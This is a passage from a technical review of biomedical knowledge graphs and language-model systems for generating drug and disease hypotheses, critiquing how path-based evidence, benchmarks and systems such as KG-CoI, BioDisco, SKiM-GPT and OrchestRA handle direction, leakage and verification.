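The first hypothesis to test would be that X treats D. Gene H connects every drug to every disease, so a path through it is weak evidence for any particular pair. If H were linked to 100 drugs and 50 diseases, its path from X to D would score 0.019, about a thirtieth of the score for the path through G. The pair Y and E ranks second in the table only because the graph contains so little about either of them.

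Himmelstein and colleagues computed this score in Hetionet for 1,206 types of path between drugs and diseases. They trained a statistical model to tell 755 known treatments from other drug–disease pairs, then ranked 209,168 pairs. They tested the ranking on treatments missing from the training set. Treatments listed in another drug database ranked above a randomly chosen other pair 85.5% of the time, and those in clinical trials did so 70.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

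According to the medical literature, 77 of the 100 drugs ranked highest for epilepsy suppress seizures and 15 provoke them. The other eight had no established effect, which made them candidates for new research.

About 76% of the support for the epilepsy predictions came from paths through drugs already used to treat the disease. So the model mostly found drugs that resemble existing ones in structure, target or side effects. That is a sensible way to find a second use for a drug, but it can't help with a disease that has no treatment.

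Many later systems use embeddings instead of paths. Training gives each node, and sometimes each type of relation, a list of numbers, so that a simple calculation on a drug's numbers and a disease's numbers gives a high score to pairs that the graph connects. The same calculation can then score pairs that the graph doesn't record. Himmelstein, Zietz and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related* that embeddings predict well, but object that they show only whether two nodes are related, not why. A researcher who wants a mechanism to test therefore still needs a path.

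### When every link is true

Consider a path of a type that is common in Hetionet:

drug X – binds – protein P – interacts with – protein Q – is associated with – epilepsy

Even if good experiments support all three links, we can't conclude that X would prevent seizures, because each link leaves out something that the inference needs.

"Binds" covers both drugs that activate a protein and drugs that block it. If P helps to calm neurons, a drug that blocks P could cause seizures. Himmelstein and colleagues give this as a reason to expect harmful drugs among their top predictions. In effect, their ranking identified drugs that affect seizures, and somebody still had to find out whether each drug prevents or causes them.

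The last link may not mean that Q causes seizures. Q may be more abundant in people with epilepsy because seizures damage cells, which then release Q. Lowering Q would then change a blood test result without reducing the seizures. PubTator 3 defines "associate" as the relation for complex or unclear relationships and has no "cause" relation between a gene and a disease, so even a gene known to cause a disease may be labeled "associate". Genetic studies usually identify a stretch of DNA that may contain several genes. For each stretch, Hetionet links the disease to the gene that the studies reported most often, which may be the wrong one.

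The middle link depends on the tissue and the stage of the disease. P and Q may bind each other in a test tube, but if the body makes P only in the liver and Q only in the brain, they never come into contact. Q might also matter while epilepsy is developing and be irrelevant in an adult who has had it for twenty years. The first link omits the dose. Hetionet includes a binding relation from BindingDB if the binding occurs at a concentration of one micromolar or less, but a safe dose of X may produce only a hundredth of that concentration in the blood. Hetionet's relations between drugs and gene activity lose still more detail, because its builders merged measurements from different cell types, doses and times into one result per drug.

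Now suppose that P is one of the cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down a large share of drugs. The path then mainly reflects how the body disposes of X. This happened in the epilepsy predictions, where the P450 enzymes contributed 5.6% of the total support, more than any other group of targets except the GABA-A receptors, which many seizure drugs act on. Highly connected nodes like these are called hubs. Some hubs in SemMedDB are general terms such as "disease" rather than biological entities. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes filtering out such terms, because they have relations with a great many entities and mean very little.

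Giving hubs less weight helps, but a gene's degree doesn't show whether it has many relations because it does many things or because many people have studied it. In their 2023 paper, Himmelstein, Zietz and colleagues test whether a pair is more closely connected than its nodes' degrees alone would explain. They compare its score with its score in copies of the graph whose relations they had shuffled at random, keeping every node's degree the same. This comparison can't supply relations that nobody has looked for. If the protein that really links X to epilepsy is obscure, the graph may contain no path through it, and the hypothesis may name Q instead. Hetionet's builders left out unapproved drugs partly because they are less studied and would be too poorly connected in the graph. A graph biased toward well-studied genes can't correct the same bias in a language model.

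A missing relation is just as ambiguous. Three laboratories may have given X to animals with epilepsy and seen no effect, or nobody may have tried. The graph is the same in both cases, and the path from X to epilepsy looks just as promising. None of PubTator 3's twelve relation types records that something had no effect. SemRep does extract negated triples, for example that the compound safrole did not affect cell growth, but only if someone published the negative result. Link prediction makes the ambiguity worse, because the usual training method treats unrecorded pairs as examples of drugs that do not work, much as TruthHypo scored unrecorded pairs as unrelated.

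Finally, the evidence can change after the graph is built. If a journal retracts the paper behind the link between P and Q, the triple remains until someone removes it. SPOKE's weekly rebuild picks up a correction only if the source database has made one. Chandak and colleagues downloaded many of PrimeKG's sources in May and June 2021. They give instructions for updating the graph, but the published version reflects the sources as they were that year.

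### What the builders answer

Builders of these graphs know about most of these problems and mainly respond by storing more information with each relation. SPOKE keeps the source of every relation and, where available, statistical details such as the p-value, so users can discard weak evidence. Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) did this when they took facts from SPOKE for *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*. They accepted a link between a drug and a disease only if the drug had reached at least a phase 3 trial, the large trials that usually come before approval, and they excluded links between genes and diseases that came from text mining.

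Such a filter would improve answers to factual questions but is harder to apply when looking for new hypotheses. A drug in a phase 3 trial for epilepsy is no longer a new idea for treating epilepsy. Removing text-mined relations also removes the recent and obscure findings that might lead to an unexpected connection.

*Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a meeting organised under the US National Institutes of Health, recommends that builders record the kind of evidence that supports each relation, mark causal claims with their strength and direction, and flag conflicting findings. It also recommends comparing successive versions of a graph to detect "knowledge drift", when recorded relations no longer match current understanding. For a common set of relation types, it suggests the Biolink model, which SPOKE follows where practical.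 An earlier paper, *Assigning factuality values to semantic relations extracted from biomedical research literature*, addresses how to separate claims presented as fact from those presented as possibilities.

More precise labels would fix some of the problems with the path from X to epilepsy. Replacing "binds" with "blocks" would show how X affects P, and recording the tissue would show that P and Q never come into contact. But a label is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. Hetionet already had directional relations, taken from experiments on gene activity. They should have been well suited to finding treatments, because a drug that lowers a gene's activity ought to help in a disease that raises it. Yet these paths improved the ranking of known treatments by only 1.7 percentage points over a shuffled graph, compared with 14.5 for the vaguer path "binds a gene associated with the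 disease". The data were noisy, and in 36% of the experiments that forced a gene to be more active, its measured activity fell.

Human curation is the other common answer, but it is slow, and experts often disagree. To build their list of known treatments, Himmelstein and colleagues asked two physicians to classify 1,388 drug-disease pairs by whether the drug treats the disease itself, treats its symptoms, or does neither. The two disagreed on 444 pairs (32%), and a third physician made the final decisions. Wu and colleagues write that expert review of whole graphs is too laborious to do at scale, and suggest using language models to assist curators, with people checking the results.

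Defenders also argue, as *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility* (2026) does, that a path is more transparent than a prediction score. They are right, since a reader would have to examine the path to notice that P is a liver enzyme. Wu and colleagues go too far when they call graphs "a source of truth" for language models, because much of their own article concerns outdated, conflicting and badly matched entries.

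Most of these remedies improve single relations, but a hypothesis depends on how the relations combine. The link between X and P may come from a human cell line, the one between P and Q from yeast, and the one between Q and epilepsy from a survey of patients. Even if all three have excellent provenance and a curator has checked each of them, none of the sources tested whether X's effect on P reaches Q in a patient's brain and is large enough to prevent a seizure.

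## Ways of combining a knowledge graph with a language model

A knowledge graph can hold all three relations between drug X and epilepsy, but someone still has to work out what they imply together. Many developers now use a language model for this. *DrugReason* (2026), which presents a system for finding new uses for existing drugs, gives the usual rationale: a graph contains only the relations it records, while a language model can propose mechanisms freely but may make them up. Combining the two might produce hypotheses that are both inventive and accurate.

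Whether it is depends largely on the job that developers give the graph.

| Job of the graph | What the user provides | What the language model does |
|---|---|---|
| Supply context | Two entities | Predicts how one affects the other |
| Give agents somewhere to search | A topic or a question | Plans searches, then writes and revises hypotheses |
| Propose candidates | A disease, a list of terms or a type of relation | Judges each candidate |
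| Check the result | Two entities | Explains how they might be connected, then corrects the explanation |

Take an invented question: would a more active gene M make scleroderma better or worse? Scleroderma hardens the skin through fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. Nobody has studied M in scleroderma, but the graph contains a path between them:

gene M – interacts with – gene N – is associated with – fibrosis – is a symptom of – scleroderma

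Suppose M's protein inhibits N's, so that a more active M would reduce the scarring. The right answer would then be "better", but the path doesn't include the information needed to reach it.

### The graph supplies the context

The simplest method is to look up relations in the graph and add them to the question the model receives. Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Scientific Hypothesis Generation with Knowledge Grounded Large Language Models*, using a system called KG-CoI (Knowledge Grounded Chain of Ideas). The same group built TruthHypo a year later.

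The user names two entities. The program searches PubTator 3's graph for chains of relations that connect them, and a language model turns the question and the chains into keywords for a search of PubMed abstracts. The model then reads the chains and the abstracts, writes out its reasoning step by step, and answers "stimulate", "inhibit" or "no relation".

Finally, the program checks the reasoning. For each step, it identifies the entities and looks for a direct relation between them in the graph. A second model decides whether that relation supports the step. The confidence score is the share of steps that pass:

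confidence = supported steps / all steps

For gene M, the model would receive the path and probably some abstracts about N and scarring. It might reason that M interacts with N, that N is associated with fibrosis, that fibrosis is a symptom of scleroderma, and that a more active M therefore makes scleroderma worse. The graph supports the first three of these four steps, so this wrong hypothesis gets a confidence of 75%. The check can't catch the mistake in the fourth step because it looks only for direct relations, and a new hypothesis proposes a relation that the graph doesn't contain.

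Xiong and colleagues tested the system by hiding relations from the graph and asking models to predict them. They used 300 questions, 100 for each possible answer, so guessing would score 33%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Question only | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning and papers | KG-CoI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47 | 57 | 69 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72 | 74 | 73 | 79 |
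| GPT-4o-mini | 70 | 73 | 77 | 83 |
| GPT-4o | 73 | 74 | 76 | 86 |

Xiong and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. GPT-4o's score fell from 86% to 75% without the graph's relations, but only to 83% without the papers. The smallest model lost more without the papers (70% to 61%) than without the graph (70% to 65%). They suggest this is because larger models learned more of the literature in training.

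The 86% probably overstates how well KG-CoI would predict new discoveries. Xiong and colleagues chose the hidden relations by moving through the graph from node to node, trying the relations with the most publications first, so many of the answers were probably in the models' training data. The literature search also covered all of PubMed, so the abstracts it retrieved could include one that reported the hidden relation. On TruthHypo's questions about later findings, the graph and the papers together raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only five points. The two tests differ in other ways, but the smaller gain on TruthHypo is what one would expect if some of KG-CoI's gain came from answers that were already published.

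On TruthHypo, Xiong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with the graph but no papers. Its F-score for whether two entities were related at all rose from 73% to 82%, but its accuracy on the full question, which includes the direction of the effect, barely changed. A chain of relations is decent evidence that two entities are related, but much weaker evidence of the direction of the effect.

One of KG-CoI's successes has this gap. The question was how carbon tetrachloride, a toxic solvent, affects the gene SLC17A5. The graph showed that carbon tetrachloride causes liver failure and that liver failure is associated with SLC17A5. Llama-3.1-8B repeated these two facts and answered "stimulate", which matched the recorded answer, but the facts fit "inhibit" equally well.

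GPT-4o at least gave a reason for the direction, arguing that SLC17A5 and carbon tetrachloride should increase together because both correlate negatively with silymarin, a milk-thistle extract. But two negative correlations don't imply a positive one. For example, people who exercise more tend to weigh less, and heavier people tend to smoke less, yet people who exercise more do not smoke more.

The confidence score can fall even when accuracy rises. With KG-CoI, the graph supported 44% of GPT-4o's reasoning steps, compared with 34% when the model reasoned without help. But for Llama-3.1-70B, the supported share fell from 35% to 31% while accuracy rose by almost six points. The score also depends on which model does the checking. Two people judged the same 100 pairs of step and relation and agreed with each other on 90. The checking model, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with one of them on 74 and the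 other on 72.

### Agents explore the graph and revise

KG-CoI searches the graph once, and someone has to name both entities beforehand. A system of agents can start from a topic and return to the graph when its first hypothesis turns out to be weak. *BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which is built on PrimeKG and PubMed and mostly uses GPT-4.1.

One agent summarises the papers on the topic, and another retrieves the part of the graph around its main terms. A "scientist" agent uses both to write three hypotheses. A "critic" then scores each hypothesis out of 20, with up to five points each for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability. A "reviewer" picks the criterion with the lowest score and orders another search of the graph or the papers, and a "refiner" rewrites the hypothesis with the results. The cycle runs up to three times but stops early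 if the score passes a threshold.

Ke and colleagues follow one example, the role of the gene GPR153 in injured blood vessels, through the whole process. The first hypothesis was that active GPR153 in the muscle cells of a vessel wall switches on inflammatory genes through the YAP/TAZ signalling pathway and so thickens the vessel's inner lining after an injury. The critic gave it 17 points. After a second pass through the graph, the refiner added the proteins CEBPB, EGR1 and GSK3B, and the score rose to 19. The final version describes a "multifaceted signalling cascade" with CEBPB, NRF1, CD7, YAP1 and GSK3B, and also scored 19.

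This looks more like decoration than improvement. The literature search had already found a 2025 paper reporting that GPR153 promotes inflammatory genes in these same muscle cells, so the core of the hypothesis was not new. The novelty came from the added proteins, one of which, CD7, is best known as a T cell surface protein. The hypothesis includes no reason for CD7 to act in a vessel wall. The verifiability score stayed at four points throughout, even in the round meant to raise it, and the critic commented that such a complex set of interactions might be hard to confirm.

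For gene M, the agents might begin with "M drives fibrosis in scleroderma through N" and end with "M drives fibrosis through a network of N and four of its neighbours". But they have an advantage over KG-CoI, because their repeated searches could find a paper in which M lowered the activity of N in liver cells. If the refiner used that paper, it would reverse the direction of the hypothesis. This depends on the reviewer requesting evidence about direction, which none of the four criteria specifically requires.

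In the first of two temporal tests, Ke and colleagues gave the system the background of each of 134 biomedical papers from August 2023 and let it search only literature up to December 2022. To prevent leakage, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in 2021. They measured how close each generated hypothesis was in meaning to the one in the paper. The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between hypotheses from unrelated papers.

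That baseline is easy to beat, since two hypotheses about the same disease will resemble each other more than hypotheses about bones and brain cells do. A better comparison would have been GPT-3.5 Turbo given the same background without the graph. Two hypotheses can also score near the median and still differ in important ways. In one pair that scored 0.65, the paper proposed that a gene called PPFIBP1 may contribute to drug resistance in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The system named a specific drug, bortezomib, and a specific mechanism, so its hypothesis could be false even if the paper's were true.

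The second test used 300 TruthHypo questions. BioDisco got the direction right for 90% of the chemical–gene pairs, 82% of the disease–gene pairs and 83% of the gene–gene pairs. Ke and colleagues left out the pairs with no relation, so guessing would score 50%, and the results are not comparable with GPT-4o's score on the full benchmark. More seriously, the system could search PubMed up to December 2024, but TruthHypo's "new" relations come from papers published from 2024 on. BioDisco could therefore have found the very papers that reported the answers, which makes this test weak evidence of its ability to predict new relations.

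To find out which parts of the system mattered, they compared five versions of it on 100 topics: GPT-4.1 alone, the agents alone, the agents with the graph and papers, the agents with the revision cycle, and everything together. An LLM judge read the hypotheses in pairs and picked the better one on each criterion. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of many matches into a ranking, then estimated the strength β of each version:

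log odds that i beats j = α + βᵢ − βⱼ

Here α is the advantage a hypothesis gets from being read first by the judge. For novelty it was 0.80, so when two hypotheses were equally good, the odds favoured the first by e^0.80, or about 2.2 to 1. This is a large bias, and Ke and colleagues were right to estimate it rather than assume it would cancel out.

Each added part raised the scores for novelty and significance, and the graph and papers helped more than the revision cycle. No version was clearly best on verifiability. When a model scored the hypotheses one at a time, novelty rose from 1.38 for GPT-4.1 alone to 2.54 for the full system, but verifiability fell from 2.82 to 2.54. Similarly, nine human experts in immunology and cardiovascular disease judged the revised hypotheses more novel than the first drafts but not easier to test.

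In the BioDisco paper, Ke and colleagues suggest that ideas often go untested because they are hard to test. They acknowledge that a system that revises its hypotheses to meet its own critic's criteria may exaggerate their value. A novel hypothesis that nobody can check is still speculative, however many searches the system ran to produce it. They did not test BioDisco's hypotheses in a laboratory.

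### A graph that the model builds itself

BioDisco depends on PrimeKG, which is several years old. *eGoT* (Sanda, Gyori and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a language model build a new graph from papers the user chooses. One application used 1,046 papers on small cell lung cancer.

The model reads the papers in overlapping pieces and extracts triples. The program then merges different names for the same thing, such as "SLE" and "lupus", by comparing their spelling and meaning. Spelling is unreliable for genes, since STK11 and STK31 are different genes whose names differ by one character. The program keeps a link from each entity to the passage it came from, so a reader can go back to the source.

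To answer a question, the model breaks it into several lines of inquiry, which Sanda and colleagues call thoughts, and scores each from 0 to 1 for how much it might contribute. For each of the best ones, the program retrieves similar passages and follows the graph outward from the entities in them. It goes two steps from an entity that closely matches the inquiry, one step from a moderate match and none from a poor one. The model summarises the results, uses them to propose new lines of inquiry, and repeats the process to a set depth before writing the answer. If someone asked about M and scleroderma, a first round might bring up N, and a second could then ask the right question, which is what controls N in scar tissue.

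The weak point is an earlier step, in which the program adds relations that no paper stated. Some come from a rule: if the graph links h to m and m to t, the program adds a link from h to t. This is Swanson's A-B-C inference, except that the program records the link as a fact rather than a possibility. In our example, the rule would link M directly to fibrosis, and applying it again would link M to scleroderma. Where parts of the graph have no connection at all, a language model guesses what the connection might be, and the program adds the guess. A later answer may rest on a relation that looks like evidence but is a model's guess. Sanda and colleagues add these links because graphs extracted from text are sparse, which is a real difficulty, but a hypothesis generator should at least mark them.

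eGoT did better than several rival retrieval methods on three general benchmarks for answering questions from documents. Those questions have answers in the documents, so the results show that it finds scattered information well. They don't show that its hypotheses are true. For hypotheses, Sanda and colleagues offer a demonstration in which the system looked for plausible connections between lupus and ultraviolet light.

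Giving a model more freedom to explore a graph can make the results worse. In *One Hypothesis Is Not Enough* (2026), a free-form agent with graph tools did worse than a plain symbolic search of the same graph.

### The graph proposes and the model judges

An agent that explores from a topic tends to return to the entities it started with. For screening thousands of possibilities, it makes more sense to find candidates with a program that needs little compute and use a language model only to judge them.

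Freeman, Millikin and colleagues (2025), in *SKiM-GPT*, find candidates by counting words. The user supplies a disease as the A term and lists of possible B and C terms, such as genes and drugs. The program looks for pairs of terms that appear in the same PubMed abstracts more often than chance would predict. Suppose that gene M appears in 400 of 37 million abstracts and gene N in 2,000. If the two were independent, the expected number of abstracts with both would be

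400 × 2,000 / 37,000,000 ≈ 0.02

so even five such abstracts would be strong evidence of an association. If N also appears with scleroderma more often than expected, the program lists M as a candidate for scleroderma. Nobody had to think of M beforehand, but if no abstract mentions M and N together, the gene never appears on the list.

Next, the user writes a template, for example "Gene M worsens disease A through its effect on gene N". A small language model, which Freeman and colleagues trained for the purpose, discards irrelevant abstracts. A large model reads the rest, scores the hypothesis from −2 (the abstracts strongly refute it) to +2 (they strongly support it), and cites the abstracts it used. Unlike KG-CoI's confidence score, this score can fall below zero when the evidence contradicts the hypothesis. If one of the five abstracts reported that M suppresses N, the model could return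 a negative score and the user would learn that the template had the direction wrong.

The filter is necessary because short names are ambiguous. "AHR" is a gene, the aryl hydrocarbon receptor, but in many clinical abstracts it means "adjusted hazard ratio", and the word count had produced a false link between diabetes and the gene. In a test on 72 abstracts, the filter kept 46 of the 48 relevant ones but let through 8 of the 24 irrelevant ones. Freeman and colleagues chose this balance to avoid losing useful evidence.

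Four experts and SKiM-GPT scored the same 14 hypotheses about drugs, genes and diseases. Agreement was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The system's median score pointed in the same direction as the experts' for all 14 hypotheses with the filter, and for 13 without it. All four experts were developers of the system, and two of them had picked the hypotheses, so an independent test might find less agreement. Each expert took about 8.4 hours to read the 159 abstracts, while the system took about 14 minutes and cost $8.62.

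The comparison measures whether the model interprets abstracts as an expert would, not whether the drugs work. These are nearly the same for an established drug, but a new hypothesis may have very few abstracts, and an expert's opinion of them is also a guess.

*Bridging the computational-experimental gap* shows this problem on a larger scale. Three graph models proposed 90 drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and a language model sorted them by what PubMed abstracts reported. It rated 15 as most promising and 17 as possibly relevant. It recovered memantine, which doctors already prescribe for the disease, and picked out the antibiotic doxycycline for follow-up. Another 28 drugs had no literature linking them to Alzheimer's, so the language model could add least about these, the most novel candidates.

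*BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, with tighter limits on what the language model generates. A graph neural network, a program that learns to score pairs of nodes from the relations around them, nominates drugs for a disease's target proteins. If it nominates any, the system skips the agent that would otherwise write hypotheses freely. The language model then ranks the drugs and looks for evidence for and against them, and the system stores each drug's path, its score and any gaps in the evidence.

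### Saving the model for the hard cases

Reading abstracts for 14 hypotheses takes little work, but a graph may contain millions of possible pairs of nodes. *HyGRAIL* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph neural network to select the pairs given to a language model. The method was tested on a materials-science graph, so its performance in medicine is unknown, though nothing in the design is specific to materials.

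The network first scores every candidate pair. Sun and colleagues choose two cut-offs using a set of pairs with known answers. Almost all pairs below the lower cut-off are unrelated, and almost all pairs above the upper one are related, so the program rejects or accepts these without further review. It sends only the pairs in between to the language model.

For each hypothesis, the program collects the best-supported relations of both entities and the short paths between them, and converts these into sentences with fixed templates. The templates describe a relation as well established, common, promising or weak, depending on how many papers support it and how distinctive it is. The language model then outputs "true" or "false" and a confidence from 0 to 100. The program accepts the hypothesis only if the output is "true" and the confidence is high enough.

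If M and scleroderma scored in the middle, the program would give the language model sentences about both and about the path through N. If they scored low, which is likely for an obscure gene with few relations, the program would reject the pair without passing it to the language model.

In the test, one in 21 pairs was a recorded link. The best version had an F-score of 0.429, compared with 0.107 for its graph network alone and 0.116 for the same system without the graph evidence. On average the language model had to review 46% of the pairs, so the method avoided a little over half of the reviews.

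Accepting every pair would give a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/21, for an F-score of 0.091, so the graph network alone was hardly better than no filter. The best version found 35% of the real links, and about 55% of the pairs it accepted were real, as calculated from its F-score. This is a substantial improvement, but it came from one particular combination of a graph network and a small language model. With a different network, the best F-score was 0.117.

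Related pairs are also much rarer in real searches than one in 21. The full materials graph has about 106,000 recorded links between chemicals and applications among 191 million possible pairs, or one in 1,800. The best version accepted 35% of the related pairs and about 1.4% of the unrelated ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a pair is related by about 25. This is far better than the factor of 3.2 estimated earlier for GPT-4o on TruthHypo, though the tests are very different. But if one pair in 1,800 is a recorded link, only a little over 1% of the accepted pairs would be recorded links. Sun and colleagues stress that an unrecorded link isn't necessarily false, and some of the other accepted pairs would be real discoveries that the graph lacks, but a researcher would still need another way to choose among them.

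### The graph checks afterwards

The systems above mostly use the graph before the model writes its final answer. The graph can also be used to check the answer afterwards. KG-CoI computes a confidence score this way, and KnowHD scored answers for TruthHypo, but neither score changes the text. Tyagin and colleagues use the check to make the model rewrite its explanation.

The user names two concepts. The program finds a path between them, collects abstracts for each link, and prompts a language model to explain how the two might be connected. SemRep then extracts triples from the explanation, as it would from a paper. A separate program, AGATHA, checks whether each triple is already known from the literature. If not, AGATHA estimates how plausible the triple is, and the triple passes if its estimate is in the top 10% when compared with those for randomly generated pairs of similar concepts.

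When a triple fails, the program marks the sentence the triple came from and finds the abstract that probably caused the error. It replaces that abstract with one about the same link that is closer in meaning to the marked sentence, and the model rewrites the explanation. The process ends when every sentence passes or after five rounds.

This check lets through more new ideas than KG-CoI's, since a claim can pass without already being on record. But a randomly chosen pair would also pass about one time in ten. The check also seems better at catching unrelated concepts than wrong directions. If the model wrongly wrote that M activates N, AGATHA might well find the pair plausible, because M and N do interact, and miss the mistake.

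Tyagin and colleagues tested the loop on 106 associations first published in 2022 or later, with only earlier abstracts as context. The error rate is the share of extracted statements that failed AGATHA's check.

| Model | No abstracts | Abstracts, no loop | Abstracts and loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 1.2% | 4.5% | 2.1% |

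The loop cut the error rate by more than half for all three models. But the program revises each explanation until it passes AGATHA's check, and that same check determines the error rate, so an improvement was almost guaranteed. The loop did not optimise for similarity to the later papers that reported the associations, and on that measure the explanations got very slightly worse.

The largest model, run without abstracts, had the lowest error rate in the table. Tyagin and colleagues point out that its training data probably included the papers from 2022 on, so the answers may have been in that data.

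SemRep also limits the method because it missed more than half of the triples in its own evaluation. If it does no better on text written by a model, most of the claims in an explanation never reach AGATHA, and the explanation could still contain several errors when the method finds none.

The explanations can still be useful. Experts in drug discovery proposed five pairs of concepts and reviewed what the system wrote about them. For the antifungal isavuconazole and the cancer drug sunitinib, the explanation was that isavuconazole blocks CYP3A4, an enzyme that breaks down sunitinib, so a patient taking both could end up with a toxic level of sunitinib. The direction of each step is clear, and a doctor could measure the sunitinib level in the patient's blood.

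### A claim of "hallucination-free" discovery

One way to try to stop a language model from inventing relations is to let it use only those in the knowledge graph. In *Democratizing Drug Discovery with an Orchestrated, Knowledge-Driven Multi-Agent Team*, Suzuki, Nakanishi and colleagues (2025) argue that this restriction is enough for OrchestRA, a system that looks for a target protein, designs a molecule to bind it and simulates how the body would handle the molecule. They describe its target discovery as "hallucination-free".

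OrchestRA's graph has 147,814 nodes and more than 13.9 million relations from 13 public databases, and physicians and pharmacists validated it. An agent translates the user's question into a database query, runs the query, and shows the path behind each answer. Suzuki and colleagues write that restricting the search to this graph "logically precludes the generation of baseless responses".

If the agent reports only what the query returns, it can't make up a gene or cite a relation that isn't in the graph, and a reader can check every link. But a relation in the graph may be false or out of date, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that checking against a graph establishes only consistency with a curated and incomplete resource. The agent may also translate the question into the wrong query and get true answers to a different question. Even when all the relations are true, the conclusion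 may not follow from them.

The evidence for the claim is a case study of pancreatic cancer. When asked for proteins associated with the disease, the agent ranked well-known genes such as KRAS highly. When asked for candidates without an approved therapy, it proposed PALLD, a protein in the cell's internal skeleton, because the graph links PALLD to an inherited form of pancreatic cancer. The link is a good reason to look at PALLD, but it doesn't show that a drug acting on the protein would help someone who already has a tumour, or whether the drug should block the protein or restore it. Suzuki and colleagues don't report how often the agent's conclusions were right, which they would need to do to support a claim about accuracy.

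In the main example, the agent was asked to "Find a drug for diabetes" and chose HNF1B, a protein that switches genes on and off. The choice had a sound basis, since people who lose one of their two working copies of the HNF1B gene can develop an inherited form of diabetes in which the cells that make insulin work poorly. After a person approved the target, another agent designed a molecule predicted to bind the part of HNF1B that attaches to DNA. Suzuki and colleagues write that the molecule might stabilise the protein's structure or inhibit its ability to bind DNA.

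A shortage of working HNF1B causes this form of diabetes, so if the molecule inhibits the protein, it would make that shortage worse. Every relation in the chain is true, but the agent went from "this gene causes diabetes" to "a molecule that binds this protein could treat diabetes" without establishing whether the molecule would activate or inhibit the protein. The work was entirely computational, so nobody knows what the molecule does to the protein in a cell.

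The same thing would happen with the hypothetical question about gene M. Every link from M to scleroderma is recorded, so an agent confined to the graph could name M as a target without inventing any links. A chemist might then spend a year making a drug that blocks M, and the drug would make patients' scarring worse.

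## Whether models use the graph they are given

An agent that names gene M as a target for scleroderma may have reasoned along the path between them in the graph, or it may have written the same hypothesis it would have written given only the two names. In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) tried to tell these cases apart by showing models different amounts of the same path. Their "endpoints" are the nodes at the two ends of a path, an enzyme and a disease, not clinical endpoints.

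### One path, four prompts

Okonkwo and colleagues merged three databases of human biochemistry into a graph of 17,449 nodes and 31,709 relations. From it they chose 550 paths, each leading from an enzyme to a rare disease. For 94.5% of these pairs, their search of PubMed found no paper that mentions both. They also kept one extra path for working out the scoring:

CDO1 – cyanoamino acid metabolism – AGXT – primary hyperoxaluria type 1

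CDO1 and AGXT are enzymes. People who inherit two faulty copies of the AGXT gene develop primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a disease in which the liver makes too much oxalate. The path connects CDO1 to the disease only through a metabolic pathway.

Six models each wrote one hypothesis per path under each of four prompts, for a total of 13,200 hypotheses. One prompt named only the enzyme, and another named the enzyme and the disease. The other two showed the whole path and instructed the model to either pick out the most meaningful step or weigh strong and weak steps before writing.

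LLM judges scored each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on relevance, mechanism, testability, novelty and evidence proportionality. Evidence proportionality measures whether the strength of a claim matches the evidence the writer was given.

| What the model saw | Relevance | Mechanism | Testability | Novelty | Evidence proportionality | Total (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme only | 1.01 | 3.09 | 4.04 | 2.74 | 1.55 | 12.43 |
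| Enzyme and disease | 3.37 | 3.23 | 3.92 | 3.58 | 2.58 | 16.68 |
| Full path, pick one step | 2.91 | 3.18 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 2.81 | 15.14 |
| Full path, weigh steps first | 2.90 | 3.16 | 3.42 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 14.96 |

The models scored highest overall when they saw only the two end nodes. With the full path, they scored higher only on evidence proportionality, by 0.23 points. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that a path keeps the claims in hypotheses closer to the evidence but doesn't make hypotheses better in general.

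Given only an enzyme, the models mostly wrote about fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. They favoured familiar subjects, as Cuccarese found with famous genes. But the prompt asked for a link to "a disease mechanism" without naming a disease, so a model could match the assigned rare disease only by luck, and the relevance score of 1.01 was almost inevitable. The full path raised the total score by 2.71 points over the enzyme alone, including 1.90 points for relevance. Most of that gain came from telling the model which disease to write about.

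### Why the two names won

The hypotheses written from two names scored 1.54 points higher than those written from the full path with the pick-one-step prompt. Novelty contributed 0.80 to this difference, relevance 0.46 and testability 0.45, while a lower score on evidence proportionality reduced it by 0.23.

Some of the lead comes from the prompts. Both full-path prompts included a warning that some relations were weak. One had an instruction to ignore weak relations, and the other had an instruction not to feel pressure to connect the enzyme to the disease. The judges took off marks for relevance if the hypothesis left out either the enzyme or the disease. For the CDO1 path, a model that follows these instructions will probably write that AGXT mutations cause hyperoxaluria. In a worked example, Okonkwo and colleagues give that answer 1 out of 5 for novelty, because it is in the textbooks.

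A model given only "CDO1" and the disease has to invent a connection. In another worked example, it proposes that a lack of CDO1 lets the amino acid cysteine build up, and that the body turns the cysteine into glyoxylate, which adds to the oxalate. The answer gets 3 for novelty but only 2 for evidence proportionality, because the model presents the glyoxylate step with a confidence that its input could not justify.

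When Okonkwo and colleagues scrambled the middle of each path but kept the prompts the same, novelty barely changed (2.79 to 2.78). The lower novelty scores are probably due more to the instruction to settle on one strong step than to anything in the path, so they don't show that a graph makes a model less inventive.

### How much of the path's advantage is built in

When the model saw the path, judges were instructed to score evidence proportionality by how intelligently the hypothesis used it. When it didn't, a hypothesis that invented an unsupported connection without admitting uncertainty could score at most 3. Almost none of the pairs had a supporting paper, and the prompt with two names included no instruction to express doubt, so a confident answer written without the path had little chance of a high score.

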